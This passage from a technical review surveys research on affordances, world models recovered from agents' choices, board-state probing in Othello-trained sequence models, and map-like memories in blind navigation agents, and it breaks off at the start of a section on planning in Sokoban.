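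Human labels also contain information that a simple success estimate lacks. Kong and colleagues point out that a knife affords grasping at the handle and cutting at the blade. A robot rewarded only for holding something might learn to pick up the knife by its blade, and every successful grasp would confirm its estimate. To learn the difference between handle and blade from its own attempts, it would need to predict a later outcome, such as whether it could then cut a banana.

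## Affordances, partial models and what competent action implies

In a 2020 paper, Khetarpal and colleagues brought Gibson's idea of affordances into reinforcement learning. They defined affordances by the intended result of each action, because whether picking up a knife by its blade counts as a success depends on what the robot was trying to do. They then used this definition to show when an agent can plan well with a model of only some of its actions. Later researchers asked what an agent that already acts well must have learned about the results of its actions.

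### Intents and affordance sets

An intent specifies, for each state, where an action should lead and with what probability. The agent need not want that result, just as Gibson's postbox affords mailing a letter whether or not the observer wants to mail one.

To measure how well action a achieves its intent in state s, Khetarpal and colleagues compare the intended probabilities, I_a, with the actual ones, P:

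d = ½ Σ_{s′} |I_a(s′ | s) − P(s′ | s, a)|

This distance, d, is 0 if the two sets of probabilities are identical and 1 if they have no outcome in common. The action satisfies its intent to degree ε if d is at most ε, so a smaller ε is a stricter standard. The affordance set consists of the state-action pairs that meet this standard.

Suppose the robot in the five-cell corridor intends each move to take it one cell, but its wheels slip one time in ten. Moving right from cell 3 should lead to cell 4 with probability 1 but does so with probability 0.9, so d = ½(0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1. Moving right in cell 5 never moves the robot, so d = 1. If ε is 0.1, the affordance set contains the eight moves that do not run into a wall. If ε is 0.05, the set is empty, even though those eight moves usually work.

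A partial model makes predictions only for some states, actions or features. MuZero's model is partial because it can leave out features that do not affect the reward. An affordance set leads to a partial model that instead leaves out actions in the states where they would fail.

### The cost of leaving things out

The simplest way to use intents is to plan as though every action achieved its intent exactly. Khetarpal and colleagues prove that an agent that does this loses at most

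2εγRmax / (1 − γ)²

compared with the best possible policy. Rmax is the largest reward for a single step. In this theorem, ε is the largest total difference between intended and actual probabilities for any state and action, without the factor of ½.

With γ = 0.9 and Rmax = 1, the most an agent can earn is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. If ε is 0.01, the agent loses at most 1.8. When ε is above about 0.056, the bound exceeds 10 and gives no information, since no agent can lose more than 10. With γ = 0.99, the bound becomes uninformative when ε is above about 0.005. A model that leaves out only the corridor robot's slips has an ε of 0.2, yet a robot using it would still set off in the right direction every time. The bound describes the worst case, and many agents will do much better.

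A second bound applies to an agent that estimates its model from data and plans with only the actions in its affordance set. With probability at least 1 − q, it loses at most

(2Rmax / (1 − γ)²) × (2γε + √(log(2|AF||Π| / q) / 2n))

Here |AF| is the number of pairs in the affordance set, |Π| is the number of policies that could be best when the agent is limited to those pairs, and n measures the amount of data.

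The square-root term reflects the risk that errors in the estimated model make a bad policy look like the best one. This risk grows with the number of policies to choose from. The corridor has 2⁵ = 32 policies if the robot can choose either move in every cell, but only 2³ = 8 if the affordance set excludes the two moves that hit a wall. Collecting four times as much data roughly halves this term, so an agent with more data can use a larger affordance set.

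A stricter standard makes the remaining actions more predictable, but it may exclude an action that the agent needs. If the only way across a gap is a jump that works half the time, an agent that excludes the jump will never get across, however accurate its model of everything else. Excluding bumps would also be a mistake for the corridor agents that find out where they are by bumping into walls. The agents in the 2020 paper can observe their position, so they do not need bumps to find it.

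Simulations showed the same trade-off. In a 19-by-19 maze, an action's chance of success varied by cell from 0.1 to 1. Agents that learned from only 25 to 200 short recordings planned best with an affordance set of intermediate size, and larger sets became better as the data increased. In other simulations, affordances made planning much faster, especially on grids larger than 15 by 15.

### Learning where actions work

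In these simulations, the researchers gave the agents their affordances, but Khetarpal and colleagues also trained networks to learn them. An agent moved around a small square room with a wall across the middle. Each action was a movement of a chosen length and direction, with some random variation. If a movement would have crossed the wall, the agent stayed where it was. A classifier learned to predict whether an action would achieve any of four intents (moving right, left, up or down). A second network learned to predict the agent's next position, but only from movements that the classifier predicted would achieve an intent. For comparison, an ordinary model learned from every movement.

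The researchers trained each kind of model five times and examined its predictions beside the wall:

| Action | Ordinary model | Model with affordances |
|---|---|---|
| Move 0.2 away from the wall | Wrong or offset in 2 of 5 runs | Nearly perfect in all 5 |
| Move 0.75 away, further than any move in training | Good in 1 of 5 runs | Reasonable in all 5 |
| Move 0.75 into the wall | Predicted passing through it | Classifier ruled the action out |

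Both kinds of model had similar average errors in training, so the averages would not have revealed this difference. The model with affordances had an easier task because it only had to learn to add each movement to the agent's position, while the ordinary model also had to learn an exception for the wall.

Like Pinto and Gupta's success estimates, the classifier's output is an anticipation that the agent can test by trying the action. But the researchers chose the four intents and wrote the function that judged whether a movement had achieved them.

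### Choices that reveal probabilities

An agent with a classifier and a predictor has an explicit, if partial, model. Brooks thought that robots could manage without one. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is impossible for an agent that can achieve a wide range of goals that take many steps, because its choices contain the information in a transition model.

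Their agent observes the full state of an environment with fixed transition probabilities and finitely many states, each of which it can reach from any other. Given a goal, it follows a deterministic policy, so it always makes the same choice in the same circumstances. A goal is a list of sub-goals to achieve in order, or a choice between several such lists. Its depth, n, is the number of sub-goals in the longest list. The agent has a failure rate of δ if, for every goal up to depth n, its probability of success is at least (1 − δ) times the highest possible.

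Suppose a researcher wants to know how often a move right takes the corridor robot from cell 3 to cell 4, and that the robot can now see which cell it is in. The researcher gives it an either-or goal:

- Begin with a move right. Then try moving right from cell 3 ten times, going back to cell 3 after each attempt, and reach cell 4 **at most** k times.
- Begin with a move left. Then make the same ten attempts and reach cell 4 **more than** k times.

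The robot cannot affect how often its wheels slip, so it can only choose the more likely option. Its first move shows which option it chose, so the researcher does not need to watch the rest. If moves succeed nine times in ten, the chance of more than 8 successes is 0.74 and the chance of more than 9 is 0.35. A perfect agent therefore moves left first when k is 8 and right first when k is 9. The researcher can conclude that the median number of successes is 9 and estimate the probability of success as 9/10.

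An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late. Richens and colleagues prove that the error in the estimated probability P̂ is still limited:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For example, if P = 0.5, the depth n = 51 and the failure rate δ = 0, the estimate is within 0.1 of the true value. A depth of 51 allows 25 attempts, because each attempt takes two sub-goals and the first move takes one. Halving the error limit takes about four times the depth. At a depth of 51, a failure rate of 0.5 raises the limit only to 0.14.

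The error limit is less informative for rare outcomes. If P = 0.01, the limit at the same depth is 0.02, twice the probability, so a robot could meet this standard of competence without having learned whether it drops one cup in a hundred or none.

The good regulator theorem of 1970 is often cited as proof that anything able to control a system must contain a model of it. Richens and colleagues point out that the "model" in that theorem is only a deterministic policy, which could take the same action in every state. Their own theorem requires much more of the agent but also shows much more about what it has learned.

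### The test on trained agents

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained ten agents for each length of recording, using recordings of random behaviour. The table gives the average error in the recovered probabilities for three of the lengths and three goal depths.

| Steps of training | Depth 10 | Depth 50 | Depth 600 |
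|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

The method still worked fairly well even though the agents failed completely at some goals and so did not meet the theorem's conditions. Increasing the depth from 50 to 600 made little difference, probably because the method was already recovering the agents' own estimates of the probabilities, which were wrong by about as much as the method's results.

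Each of these agents built an explicit transition model from its training data and used it to plan. The experiment therefore shows that researchers can recover such a model from an agent's choices alone. It does not test the more surprising claim that agents trained without an explicit model have learned one anyway.

### Agents with only immediate goals

A companion theorem covers agents that pursue goals only for the next step. Even if such an agent is perfect, its choices put no limit on any single transition probability. For example, the best way to get from cell 3 to cell 4 in one step is to move right, whether this works nine times in ten or one time in ten. The choice shows that moving right is at least as likely to work as moving left, but either probability could be anywhere between 0 and 1.

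An agent with immediate goals only has to rank its actions. The same is largely true of a robot that always takes the most promising grasp. Its network may estimate the probability of success, as Pinto and Gupta's did, but the robot could choose equally well using scores that rank the grasps correctly but have no meaning as probabilities. Long either-or goals are different because the agent has to compare the chances of two different outcomes of the same action.

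A sceptic could object that these goals barely differ from questions about probability. To choose between "at most 12 successes in 25" and "more than 12", an agent has to judge whether the action works more than about half the time, so it is no surprise that an agent that always chooses well has this information. Richens and colleagues could reply that they assume only competence, which an outsider can measure, and that the proof needs only a small set of such goals.

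The reply defends the theorem but does not make it easier to apply. A robot that follows instructions such as "pick up the sponge" has probably never had to choose between options like these, so its success at ordinary tasks does not show that it meets the theorem's conditions.

### Competence with afforded actions

*Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues, 2026) relaxes the requirement that an agent be competent with every action in every state, which no household robot will meet. The agent has to be competent only with the actions in its affordance set, and it is allowed to fail at some tasks. Its actions are now whole skills, such as picking up an orange block and putting it down at a chosen place.

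They also distinguish affordances that hold across tasks from those that depend on the task. A robot arm can pick up an uncovered block whether it is building a tower or clearing the table. But it can put one block inside another only in tasks that include a hollow block of the right size.

Their theorem uses the same either-or goals. Let ζ be the shortfall in success probability that counts as acceptable, δ the probability that the agent exceeds this shortfall on a task, and n the number of attempts. For any margin m above 0, the probability that the estimate is wrong by φ + m or more is at most

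ρ^{nm} / (1 − ρ)

where φ = ½√((1 + ζ) / (n(1 − ζ))) and ρ = 2√(δ(1 − δ)).

For example, with 100 attempts and ζ = 0, φ is 0.05. If the agent chooses badly on 1% of tasks, the chance of an error of 0.1 or more is at most 0.0004. If it chooses badly on 10% of tasks, that chance is at most 0.19. At 25%, the formula gives a number above 1, so it doesn't limit the chance.

The proof assumes that the agent's failures on different tasks are independent, which is hard to accept. Suppose the corridor robot acts as if its wheels slip three times in ten, when they really slip once in ten. In 100 attempts it expects about 70 successes instead of 90, so it chooses wrongly for every k from 70 to 89. These mistakes all bias the estimate in the same direction, whereas independent mistakes would be scattered among correct answers, which would limit their effect.

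Khetarpal and colleagues also calculate how much planning a partial model can save. Suppose a robot has 40 actions, 10 of them afforded, and only one sequence of four actions completes its task. If it tries sequences at random, it needs 40⁴ = 2,560,000 attempts on average with all its actions, but 10⁴ = 10,000 with the afforded ones. But if the affordance set lacks one of the four actions, the robot will never succeed.

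To guard against this, the planner can occasionally try an excluded action. Khetarpal and colleagues describe a method that adjusts how often this happens. For a sequence of L actions, the method needs at most e(2L + 3) times as many attempts as it would with the best fixed frequency, where e is about 2.718. In the example this factor is about 30, so the robot would need at most about 300,000 attempts, still far fewer than with all 40 actions.

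### Moving blocks with a language model

Khetarpal and colleagues then used a language model to help a simulated robot arm move blocks close together. The language model listed the actions the robot could perform in the current state and predicted the state that would follow each one. The planner could run four simulations, each looking up to ten steps ahead. In one comparison, the language model predicted results for all actions, not just the afforded ones. In another, a program supplied the correct affordances.

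With three blocks, the averages over four runs were:

| | All actions | Affordances from the language model | Affordances from the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulations needed to find a reward | None found in 4 | 2.75 | 2.5 |
| Calls to the language model | 40 | 43.25 | 15.75 |
| Steps to complete the task | More than 10 | 5 | 2 |

Affordances also helped when there were more blocks. With five blocks, they raised the average reward the robot earned when carrying out its plans from 0.79 to 1.56. With seven, they raised it from −0.84 to 0.21, but results with affordances varied widely between runs (standard deviation 0.62). Four runs are too few to measure such differences precisely.

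The researchers also put the affordance rules in the prompt. One rule was that a block is movable only if its colour is present and nothing is on top of it. The language model applied these rules to each scene, but the experiment does not show that it had learned for itself what the robot could do. With three blocks, using the language model to find affordances also did not reduce the number of calls, because listing the possible actions takes calls too.

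In a separate demonstration with three-block stacking, the planner used the simulator itself as a perfect model of what each action would do, but it still failed when its affordances were inaccurate. None of these experiments tests the theorem about competent agents, because nobody tried to recover a model from the robot's choices.

### Certifying one transition at a time

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, criticise the idea that an agent could be uniformly competent. They prove that an imperfect agent will exceed any fixed failure rate below 1 on some sufficiently long goal. For example, an agent that does 99% as well as possible on one sub-goal will do only about 0.7% as well as possible (0.99⁵⁰⁰) on a goal that repeats it 500 times.

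This does not contradict the theorem of Richens and colleagues, which applies to goals of a fixed depth. But they also conclude that even an agent with a high failure rate must have a very accurate model if it can achieve long enough goals. Few real agents could keep their failure rate fixed as their goals grew longer, so this conclusion has little practical use. The proof by Lu and colleagues covers only policies that depend on the current state and the goal, whereas Richens and colleagues also allow memory.

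Lu and colleagues propose examining one transition at a time. A robot that has to unlock a door needs to know whether the key will turn, but it may not matter if the robot is wrong about a corner it never visits. The researcher uses goals for which the best possible success rate depends only on the transition in question. Each goal offers a choice between exactly r successes in n attempts and exactly r + 1. If the agent has a failure rate of at most δ on these goals, each choice narrows the range in which the probability can lie. The method certifies the transition if the true probability falls within the final range, and the error of the estimate is then at most

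1 / (2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P) / (1 − 2δ)

With P = 0.5, 100 attempts and δ = 0.01, this is about 0.008. The general bound of Richens and colleagues gives 0.05 for the same number of attempts. They also have a sharper bound for nearly perfect agents, so the improvement is smaller than this comparison suggests.

The method requires the true probability, or a good estimate of it from a simulator or past data, so it can be used to audit an agent but not to learn how the world works. Lu and colleagues argue that some outside check of this kind is necessary, because one can always invent a false model in which an incompetent agent looks competent. For example, a corridor robot that goes left whenever someone sends it to cell 5 looks competent in a model where "left" moves it to the right.

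In a simulation with 20 states, the estimates for certified transitions became more accurate as the number of attempts increased, while those for uncertified transitions did not. The procedure partly guaranteed this result, because it certifies a transition only if the true probability is consistent with the agent's choices. A more informative test used a maze of 625 cells. The agent consistently fetched a key and unlocked a door when the researchers placed them at certified transitions, but it often got stuck in loops when they placed a pen and paper at uncertified ones. These agents planned with explicit models, so the test does not show how well certification would work for a policy trained without one.

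### What a policy determines and what an agent stores

Richens and colleagues say they have proved that a model exists in the agent's policy, not that the agent uses it to plan. The second claim is much stronger. Suppose a running coach can tell you which of any two runners on her team is faster. Her answers determine a ranking of the whole team, even if she has never put the runners in order. Similarly, a huge table listing the right action for every goal and history would determine how often the corridor robot slips, without containing an entry for that probability.

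The probability may not be readable from the agent's activations either. Richens and colleagues reason that a capable agent's activations must encode a world model because they determine its choices. This is true only of the activations for all the goals taken together. Recovering one probability with 25 attempts can take up to 25 different goals, and an environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 probabilities. While the agent pursues any one goal, its latent state needs only enough information to choose the next action, so a probe trained on that state could fail to find a probability that the agent's choices across different goals determine.

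An agent might have an accurate model but plan badly with it, and a probe could then find knowledge that its choices do not reveal. If the agent plans well with a false model, its choices reveal the false model. Richens and colleagues show that their method recovers an agent's beliefs if the agent acts almost optimally given those beliefs. To find out whether the beliefs are true, a researcher has to know how well the agent does in the real environment.

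The assumptions exclude most robots. Many robot policies choose their actions partly at random, a robot's joints can take infinitely many positions, and a camera shows only part of the scene. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear what an agent would have to learn about things it cannot observe. In the five-cell corridor, an agent that feels only bumps can tell the middle cells apart by predicting longer runs of moves, so competence at long goals might reveal something about hidden states too, though none of these theorems establishes this.

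This can be read as support for either account of representation. The probabilities recovered from the agent's choices are how likely each outcome is if it takes a given action, which is the kind of content the interactive account requires. A defender of the encoding account can reply that these probabilities count as accurate because they match the real ones, but only the researcher makes that comparison. If the corridor robot's policy is frozen and its wheels wear down until they slip half the time, it will keep choosing as though they slipped one time in ten, and the probability recovered from its choices will be false.

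## Board states and legal moves in trained sequence models

Richens and colleagues used an agent's choices to infer what it had learned. Other researchers have looked for such knowledge directly in a network's latent state, many using the board game Othello. The game involves no body, but it lets researchers distinguish a record of the present situation from a record of the actions the situation allows.

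In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board, which starts with four discs in the centre. Each new disc must trap a straight line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of the player's colour. The trapped discs then change colour. *MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) describes such games with a validation rule, which gives the legal moves for each board, and an update rule, which gives the new board after each move. A short program can therefore calculate the board and the legal moves exactly after any sequence of moves.

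Different boards can allow the same moves. Suppose the first two squares of a row hold your opponent's discs and the rest are empty. You can't play on the third square, because you have no disc at the other end of the line. If the second disc were yours, you still couldn't play there, because you would have nothing to trap. The row gives you the same legal moves in both cases, but your opponent could play on the third square next turn only in the second case. A network that tracked only the current legal moves could treat the two rows as identical, much as single moves cannot distinguish the middle cells of the corridor.

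### Reading the board and changing it

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a network, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. The network received only the squares played, in order, without the rules or a picture of the board, and learned to predict the next one. On new games, its most likely next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Memorisation cannot explain this, because another network did almost as well after training on games that used only three of the four possible opening moves.

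The network was less reliable over whole games. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) had it generate 1,000 games by sampling each move from its predicted probabilities, and 115 of the games contained an illegal move.

Li and colleagues trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time. Nonlinear probes, which were small neural networks, were wrong 1.7% of the time at the best layer. Nonlinear probes trained on a version of Othello-GPT with random weights were wrong about 26% of the time.

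They then intervened to find out whether the network used this information. To change one disc from white to black, they repeatedly adjusted the latent state h:

h ← h − α ∂L/∂h

L measures how far the probe's output is from the altered board, and α sets the size of each adjustment. They made these adjustments at several successive layers, because later layers could otherwise restore the original board. If the altered board had N legal moves, they compared these with the network's N most likely moves and counted the legal moves it missed and the illegal moves it included. The intervention reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. It worked equally well on boards that no legal game could produce, so the network was not simply recalling moves from similar games.

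Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that linear probes also work if a disc is labelled "mine" when it belongs to the player about to move and "yours" when it belongs to the opponent. With these labels, the probes were right 99.6% of the time at the best layer, compared with 75% when discs were labelled black or white.

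The choice of labels affects what a linear probe can recover. Let m be 1 if a disc is "mine" and −1 if it is "yours", and let s be 1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. The disc is black when m × s = 1 and white when m × s = −1. No weighted sum of m and s equals their product in all four cases, so a linear probe cannot recover the colour from a latent state that stores only m and s, even though the two together determine it.

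Nanda and colleagues also changed the model's board state by adding the probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" to the latent state. This reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10 when they changed a disc's colour, and from 2.73 to 0.02 when they erased a disc. The labels "mine" and "yours" suit an agent that has to act, because they make the rule for a legal move the same for both players. But they still describe every square, so a defender of the encoding account can call them a code for the board from the current player's point of view.

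*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) gives the usual explanation of these results, that the network first updates its record of the board and then works out the legal moves. Nanda and colleagues found, however, that from about the thirtieth move the network often had all the legal moves right at an earlier layer than the board. Empty squares are more likely to be legal late in the game, so a simpler rule may be enough to find the legal moves. Changing the network's record of the board still changed the predicted moves at this stage, which suggests that the network combines this record with shortcuts.

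### Other networks and other rules

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, extended the work to seven language models, including Llama 2 and Mistral. After training on the full set of random games, every model predicted an illegal next move less than 0.1% of the time. When the models generated two moves in a row, the error rates were between 2.8% and 6.2%.

Yuan and Søgaard looked for a linear map that would align one model's latent states with another's, instead of training probes to read the board. After alignment, the average cosine similarity was between 0.69 and 0.97. They consider this stronger evidence for a learned board than the earlier probes. However, the method compares the models with each other and not with the board, so the models' states might align because they all track legal moves. The models in this comparison were also trained on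 only 20,000 games each, and with that many random games they still predicted illegal moves 24% to 38% of the time.

Chawla and colleagues trained one network on both ordinary Othello and DelFlank, one of their variants of the game. In DelFlank, a player may move to any empty square beside one of their own discs, and trapped discs disappear instead of changing colour. A probe trained on ordinary Othello could change the network's representation of the board in DelFlank almost as effectively as a probe trained on DelFlank. This favours the view that the probes find discs. If the direction for a disc stood for a set of legal moves in ordinary Othello, adding it should not produce the right moves under a different rule.

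### Control tasks and the limits of probes

A successful probe does not show that the network computed the board state, because, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out, a nonlinear probe might compute it itself. The test with random weights makes this less likely, since the nonlinear probe did badly on that network even though its latent state also depends on the moves. But a trained network might store the moves in a form that makes the board easier for the probe to compute.

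In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed another check for probes of language models, the control task. The researcher gives each word a random label, which stays the same wherever the word appears, and trains a probe to predict these labels. The network cannot have learned the labels, so a high score means that the probe itself can memorise arbitrary pairings. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

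In Othello, a researcher could create a control task by randomly assigning one of two labels to each of the 60 playable squares and training a probe to report the label of the latest move. If the probe scored 98% on the board, that would be weak evidence about the network if it also scored 95% on the control task, but much more convincing if it scored 55%. Similarity scores also need controls. When Chawla and colleagues rotated sets of random probe weights to match each other as closely as possible, the average cosine similarity was already about 0.68.

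Neither control shows that the network uses the information. Probes also depend on the researcher's choice of labels, as the failure with black and white labels shows. A latent state may contain several readable properties at once. Cao and colleagues trained a linear probe to tell whether the latest move was legal, and it was right 89% of the time. Their linear probe for the board was right more than 99% of the time, but this does not mean that the network represents boards better than legality, because the legality probe had to judge illegal moves, which were absent from the network's training data.

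Interventions come closer to showing that the network uses a representation, but researchers score them by the legal moves the network predicts. Changing a disc that doesn't affect the legal moves therefore cannot show whether the network keeps track of that disc.

### The inductive bias probe

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested how a network generalises when it learns something new. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to extend a few examples in one way and not another. If a network's knowledge of Othello is organised around boards, it should treat two sequences of moves alike when they lead to the same board. The inductive bias probe tests this in four steps:

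1. Give each board a random label, 0 or 1, so that all sequences leading to that board share it.
2. Retrain the network on 100 labelled sequences.
3. Record the labels it predicts for other sequences.
4. Start again from the original network with new random labels, until there are 100 retrained networks.

The predictions for unfamiliar boards have no correct answer, because the labels are random. What matters is which sequences receive the same prediction. If ŷᵢ and ŷⱼ are the predictions for two sequences, the two measures are

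respecting state = P(ŷᵢ = ŷⱼ | same state)

distinguishing state = 1 − P(ŷᵢ = ŷⱼ | different states)

In the five-cell corridor, for example, "right, right" and "right, right, right, left" both lead from cell 1 to cell 3. A network that respects state gives both sequences the same label every time. Cells 3 and 4 should receive the same label only about half the time, the rate at which two random labels match. A network that always predicted 0 would respect state perfectly but would not distinguish between states. Vafa and colleagues rescale both measures so that 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than an uninformative model.

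They applied the test to Othello and to a "lattice" that is nearly the same as the corridor. The agent starts in cell 1 and moves left, moves right or stays put. A move into a wall is illegal instead of causing a bump. They trained five kinds of network to predict the next move. The networks' most likely moves were always legal in the corridor with five cells and at least 99.2% legal in Othello, but their scores on the new test were much lower:

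| Network | Corridor, respecting | Corridor, distinguishing | Othello, respecting | Othello, distinguishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Transformer | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Mamba | 0.57 | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

The transformer, the type of network used in Othello-GPT, did worst in the corridor. One possible reason is that a transformer can look back at every earlier move, while the other four networks carry a summary forward from step to step and so have to keep anything that will matter later. In Othello, a transformer not trained to predict moves scored 0.71 for respecting state and 0.84 for distinguishing it. Training therefore left the first score almost unchanged and lowered the second.

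These scores depend on the details of the test. With 500 labelled sequences instead of 100, the trained transformer scored higher for distinguishing boards (0.85) but lower for respecting them (0.58). The Othello test covered only the first ten moves. Vafa and colleagues chose openings that rearranged the same moves, so that a network could not succeed just by noticing which squares the players had used.

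### Wrong boards with the right moves

Vafa and colleagues suspected that the networks were grouping boards by their legal moves. They first retrained networks on one million games to predict the whole board. The predicted boards often contained mistakes, but the incorrect boards frequently had the same legal moves as the true ones. In the row described earlier, for instance, a network could get the second disc wrong without changing the current player's legal moves.

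They then returned to the inductive bias probe and split the pairs of different states by whether both states had the same legal moves. In the corridor, only the three middle cells have the same legal moves. A network that groups states by legal moves should have more trouble distinguishing two states whose legal moves match.

All five networks scored lower at distinguishing states with the same legal moves than states with different ones. In Othello, the transformer scored 0.46 for boards with the same legal moves and 0.63 for boards with different ones, while Mamba scored 0.49 and 0.73. In the corridor, the corresponding scores were 0.63 and 0.71 for the transformer and 0.76 and 0.93 for Mamba.

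The result supports the hypothesis but has another possible explanation. Cells with the same legal moves are also closer together, averaging 1.3 cells apart, compared with 2.3 for other pairs. A network that gave nearby cells similar labels would show the same kind of gap. Boards with the same legal moves may also be more similar in other ways. If the networks had kept only legal moves, their scores for matching pairs should have been close to 0, but they were between 0.46 and 0.87.

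### Information, use and generalisation

The two lines of research are compatible because they test different things. Probes show that the latent state contains nearly the whole board, and interventions show that changing this information changes the predicted moves. The inductive bias probe shows which similarities guide the network when it learns from a few new examples.

A simplified case shows how a network can contain information without generalising by it. Suppose the latent state is (10a, b), where a is 1 if a certain move is legal and −1 if it is not, and b is 1 or −1 depending on the colour of a disc that does not affect that move. A linear probe can read b perfectly by giving the first number a weight of 0. Now suppose someone trains a new output on a few boards where a, b and the correct label are all equal. If the weights start at 0, gradient descent changes them in the ratio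 10 to 1, so the output is proportional to

10 × 10a + 1 × b = 100a + b

On a new board where a and b differ, the output will follow a. The network has generalised according to which moves are legal, even though b was present throughout. Retraining a whole network is more complicated, but the same kind of imbalance could explain the results of Vafa and colleagues.

Other tests in the same paper support this explanation. Vafa and colleagues retrained the networks to judge which colour had more discs, which depends on the board and not just on the legal moves. The transformer that had learned to predict Othello moves was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for one that had not, so learning to predict moves evidently gave it useful information about the board.

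The training task also favors grouping boards by legal moves. In the random games, every legal move is equally likely, so the ideal prediction gives each of a board's k legal moves a probability of 1/k. Two boards with the same legal moves therefore require the same next-move prediction. The difference between them matters only for predicting later moves, which a transformer can do at that point from the full move sequence.

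Networks trained on games between skilled players can benefit from tracking more than which moves are legal, because a good move depends on more than legality. Li and colleagues trained such a network and measured how changing each square affected its preferred move. Many squares mattered besides those that made the move legal, whereas in the network trained on random games, the squares that made the move legal were almost always the only ones that mattered. But the researchers had only about 140,000 expert games, and this network's most likely move was illegal 5% of the time. Cao and colleagues report that Vafa and others found that a network trained on championship games could accept a move after one opening and reject it after another that led to the same board.

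The tendency to group boards by legal moves gives the interactive account some support, since a legal move is an action that the situation allows. But a player can know that a move is legal without knowing what it will do. NoMidFlip, another of Chawla and colleagues' variants, has the same validation rule as ordinary Othello, but only the outermost two trapped discs change colour. The same move on the same board can therefore be legal in both games and have different results. Othello-GPT, however, keeps some information about results, since Nanda and colleagues could read from its latent state which discs the latest move had flipped.

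Legality also depends only on the board and whose turn it is. Unlike an affordance, it does not vary with the player's body or skills, so anyone who takes over a player's turn has the same legal moves.

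## Action possibilities inside embodied networks

Listing what a robot can do is much harder than listing the legal moves in Othello, so researchers who probe embodied networks have mostly looked for properties that are easier to label, such as where the walls are or what the agent went on to do.

What an agent will do is different from what it could do. Suppose a robot can pass a table on either side and plans to go left. Whether it could go right instead depends on the room and on the robot's width. If someone blocks the right side, that alternative disappears but the plan stays the same, so a latent state that tracked only the plan would not change. On the interactive account, the state must track the alternatives as well. Bickhard's frog, for example, chooses between flicking its tongue and jumping into the water by comparing their outcomes.

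### Navigating without sight

Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, trained an agent that had almost as little information as the one in the five-cell corridor. The agent was a simulated cylinder, 20 centimetres wide, that moved through three-dimensional copies of real houses. It could step forward, turn left or right, or stop. It received the coordinates of a goal but had no camera or sense of touch, and sensed only its own movement, which also gave its position relative to the start. Its reward depended only on approaching and reaching the goal.

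In houses it had never visited, the agent reached the goal 95% of the time, usually by following walls. On a measure that scores each attempt from 0 for failure to 100% for taking the shortest path, it averaged 63%. A simple wall-following rule averaged 46%, even with advance information about which way to turn at each wall. With memory of only the latest observation, the agent almost never succeeded. Its performance improved with longer memory, up to about 1,000 steps.

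A linear probe decoded from this memory whether the agent's last action had caused a collision with 98% accuracy, compared with 50% for random guessing. Ten of the memory's 3,072 numbers were enough for 96%. Random guessing is a weak baseline, because an untrained network might also retain enough about the last two positions to show that a step forward had failed. The probe also concerns an action the agent has already taken, so in the corridor it would correspond to "just bumped" rather than "would bump".

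A map of free floor comes closer to a record of action possibilities, since it includes places the agent could go but has not been. Wijmans and colleagues trained a separate network to draw such a map of the area within 2.5 metres of the agent's path, using the agent's final memory. They scored each map by dividing the area where the predicted and true free floor overlapped by the total area the two covered. The average score was 32.5% with the trained agent's memory and 12.5% with the memory of an untrained network that had followed the same path. The map-drawing network supplied some of the detail itself. For instance, when the agent had followed one wall of a corridor, the network often drew a parallel wall on the other side, which it could have learned to do from other houses.

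To test whether the memory helped navigation, the researchers gave it to a second agent, which made the same journey from the start. This agent scored 85% for efficiency, 22 points more than the first. Second agents given a blank memory or one from an untrained network scored about 13 points lower than this, so 13 points is a better estimate of the memory's contribution. The trained memory was equally useful for the return journey, and it let the second agent take shortcuts through places the first had never visited.

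The transplant shows that the memory contains information another agent can learn to use, but not that the first agent used it in the same way. A more direct test would be to edit the first agent's memory mid-journey, for example by adding a wall, and see whether the agent went round it.

The memory was also selective. When Wijmans and colleagues trained a network to recover the agent's past positions, it made larger errors for detours that looped back on themselves. This fits the interactive account, because a dead end the agent has left hardly affects what it should do next. A defender of the encoding account could reply that a map can leave out dead ends and still represent the environment.

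It is unclear how far these results extend to robots that can see. The researchers found no conclusive evidence of such maps in agents with a depth camera, and suggest that these agents had easier ways to solve the task. As Brooks argued, a robot that can look again has less need to store a map.

### Plans in Sokoban

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player moves around a grid and pushes boxes onto targets. Some pushes can't be undone and make the puzzle unsolvable, so planning ahead helps. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that learned the game from rewards, without an explicit world model. Each of its three layers keeps 32 numbers for every square of the eight-by-eight grid, and the network updates them three times before each move.

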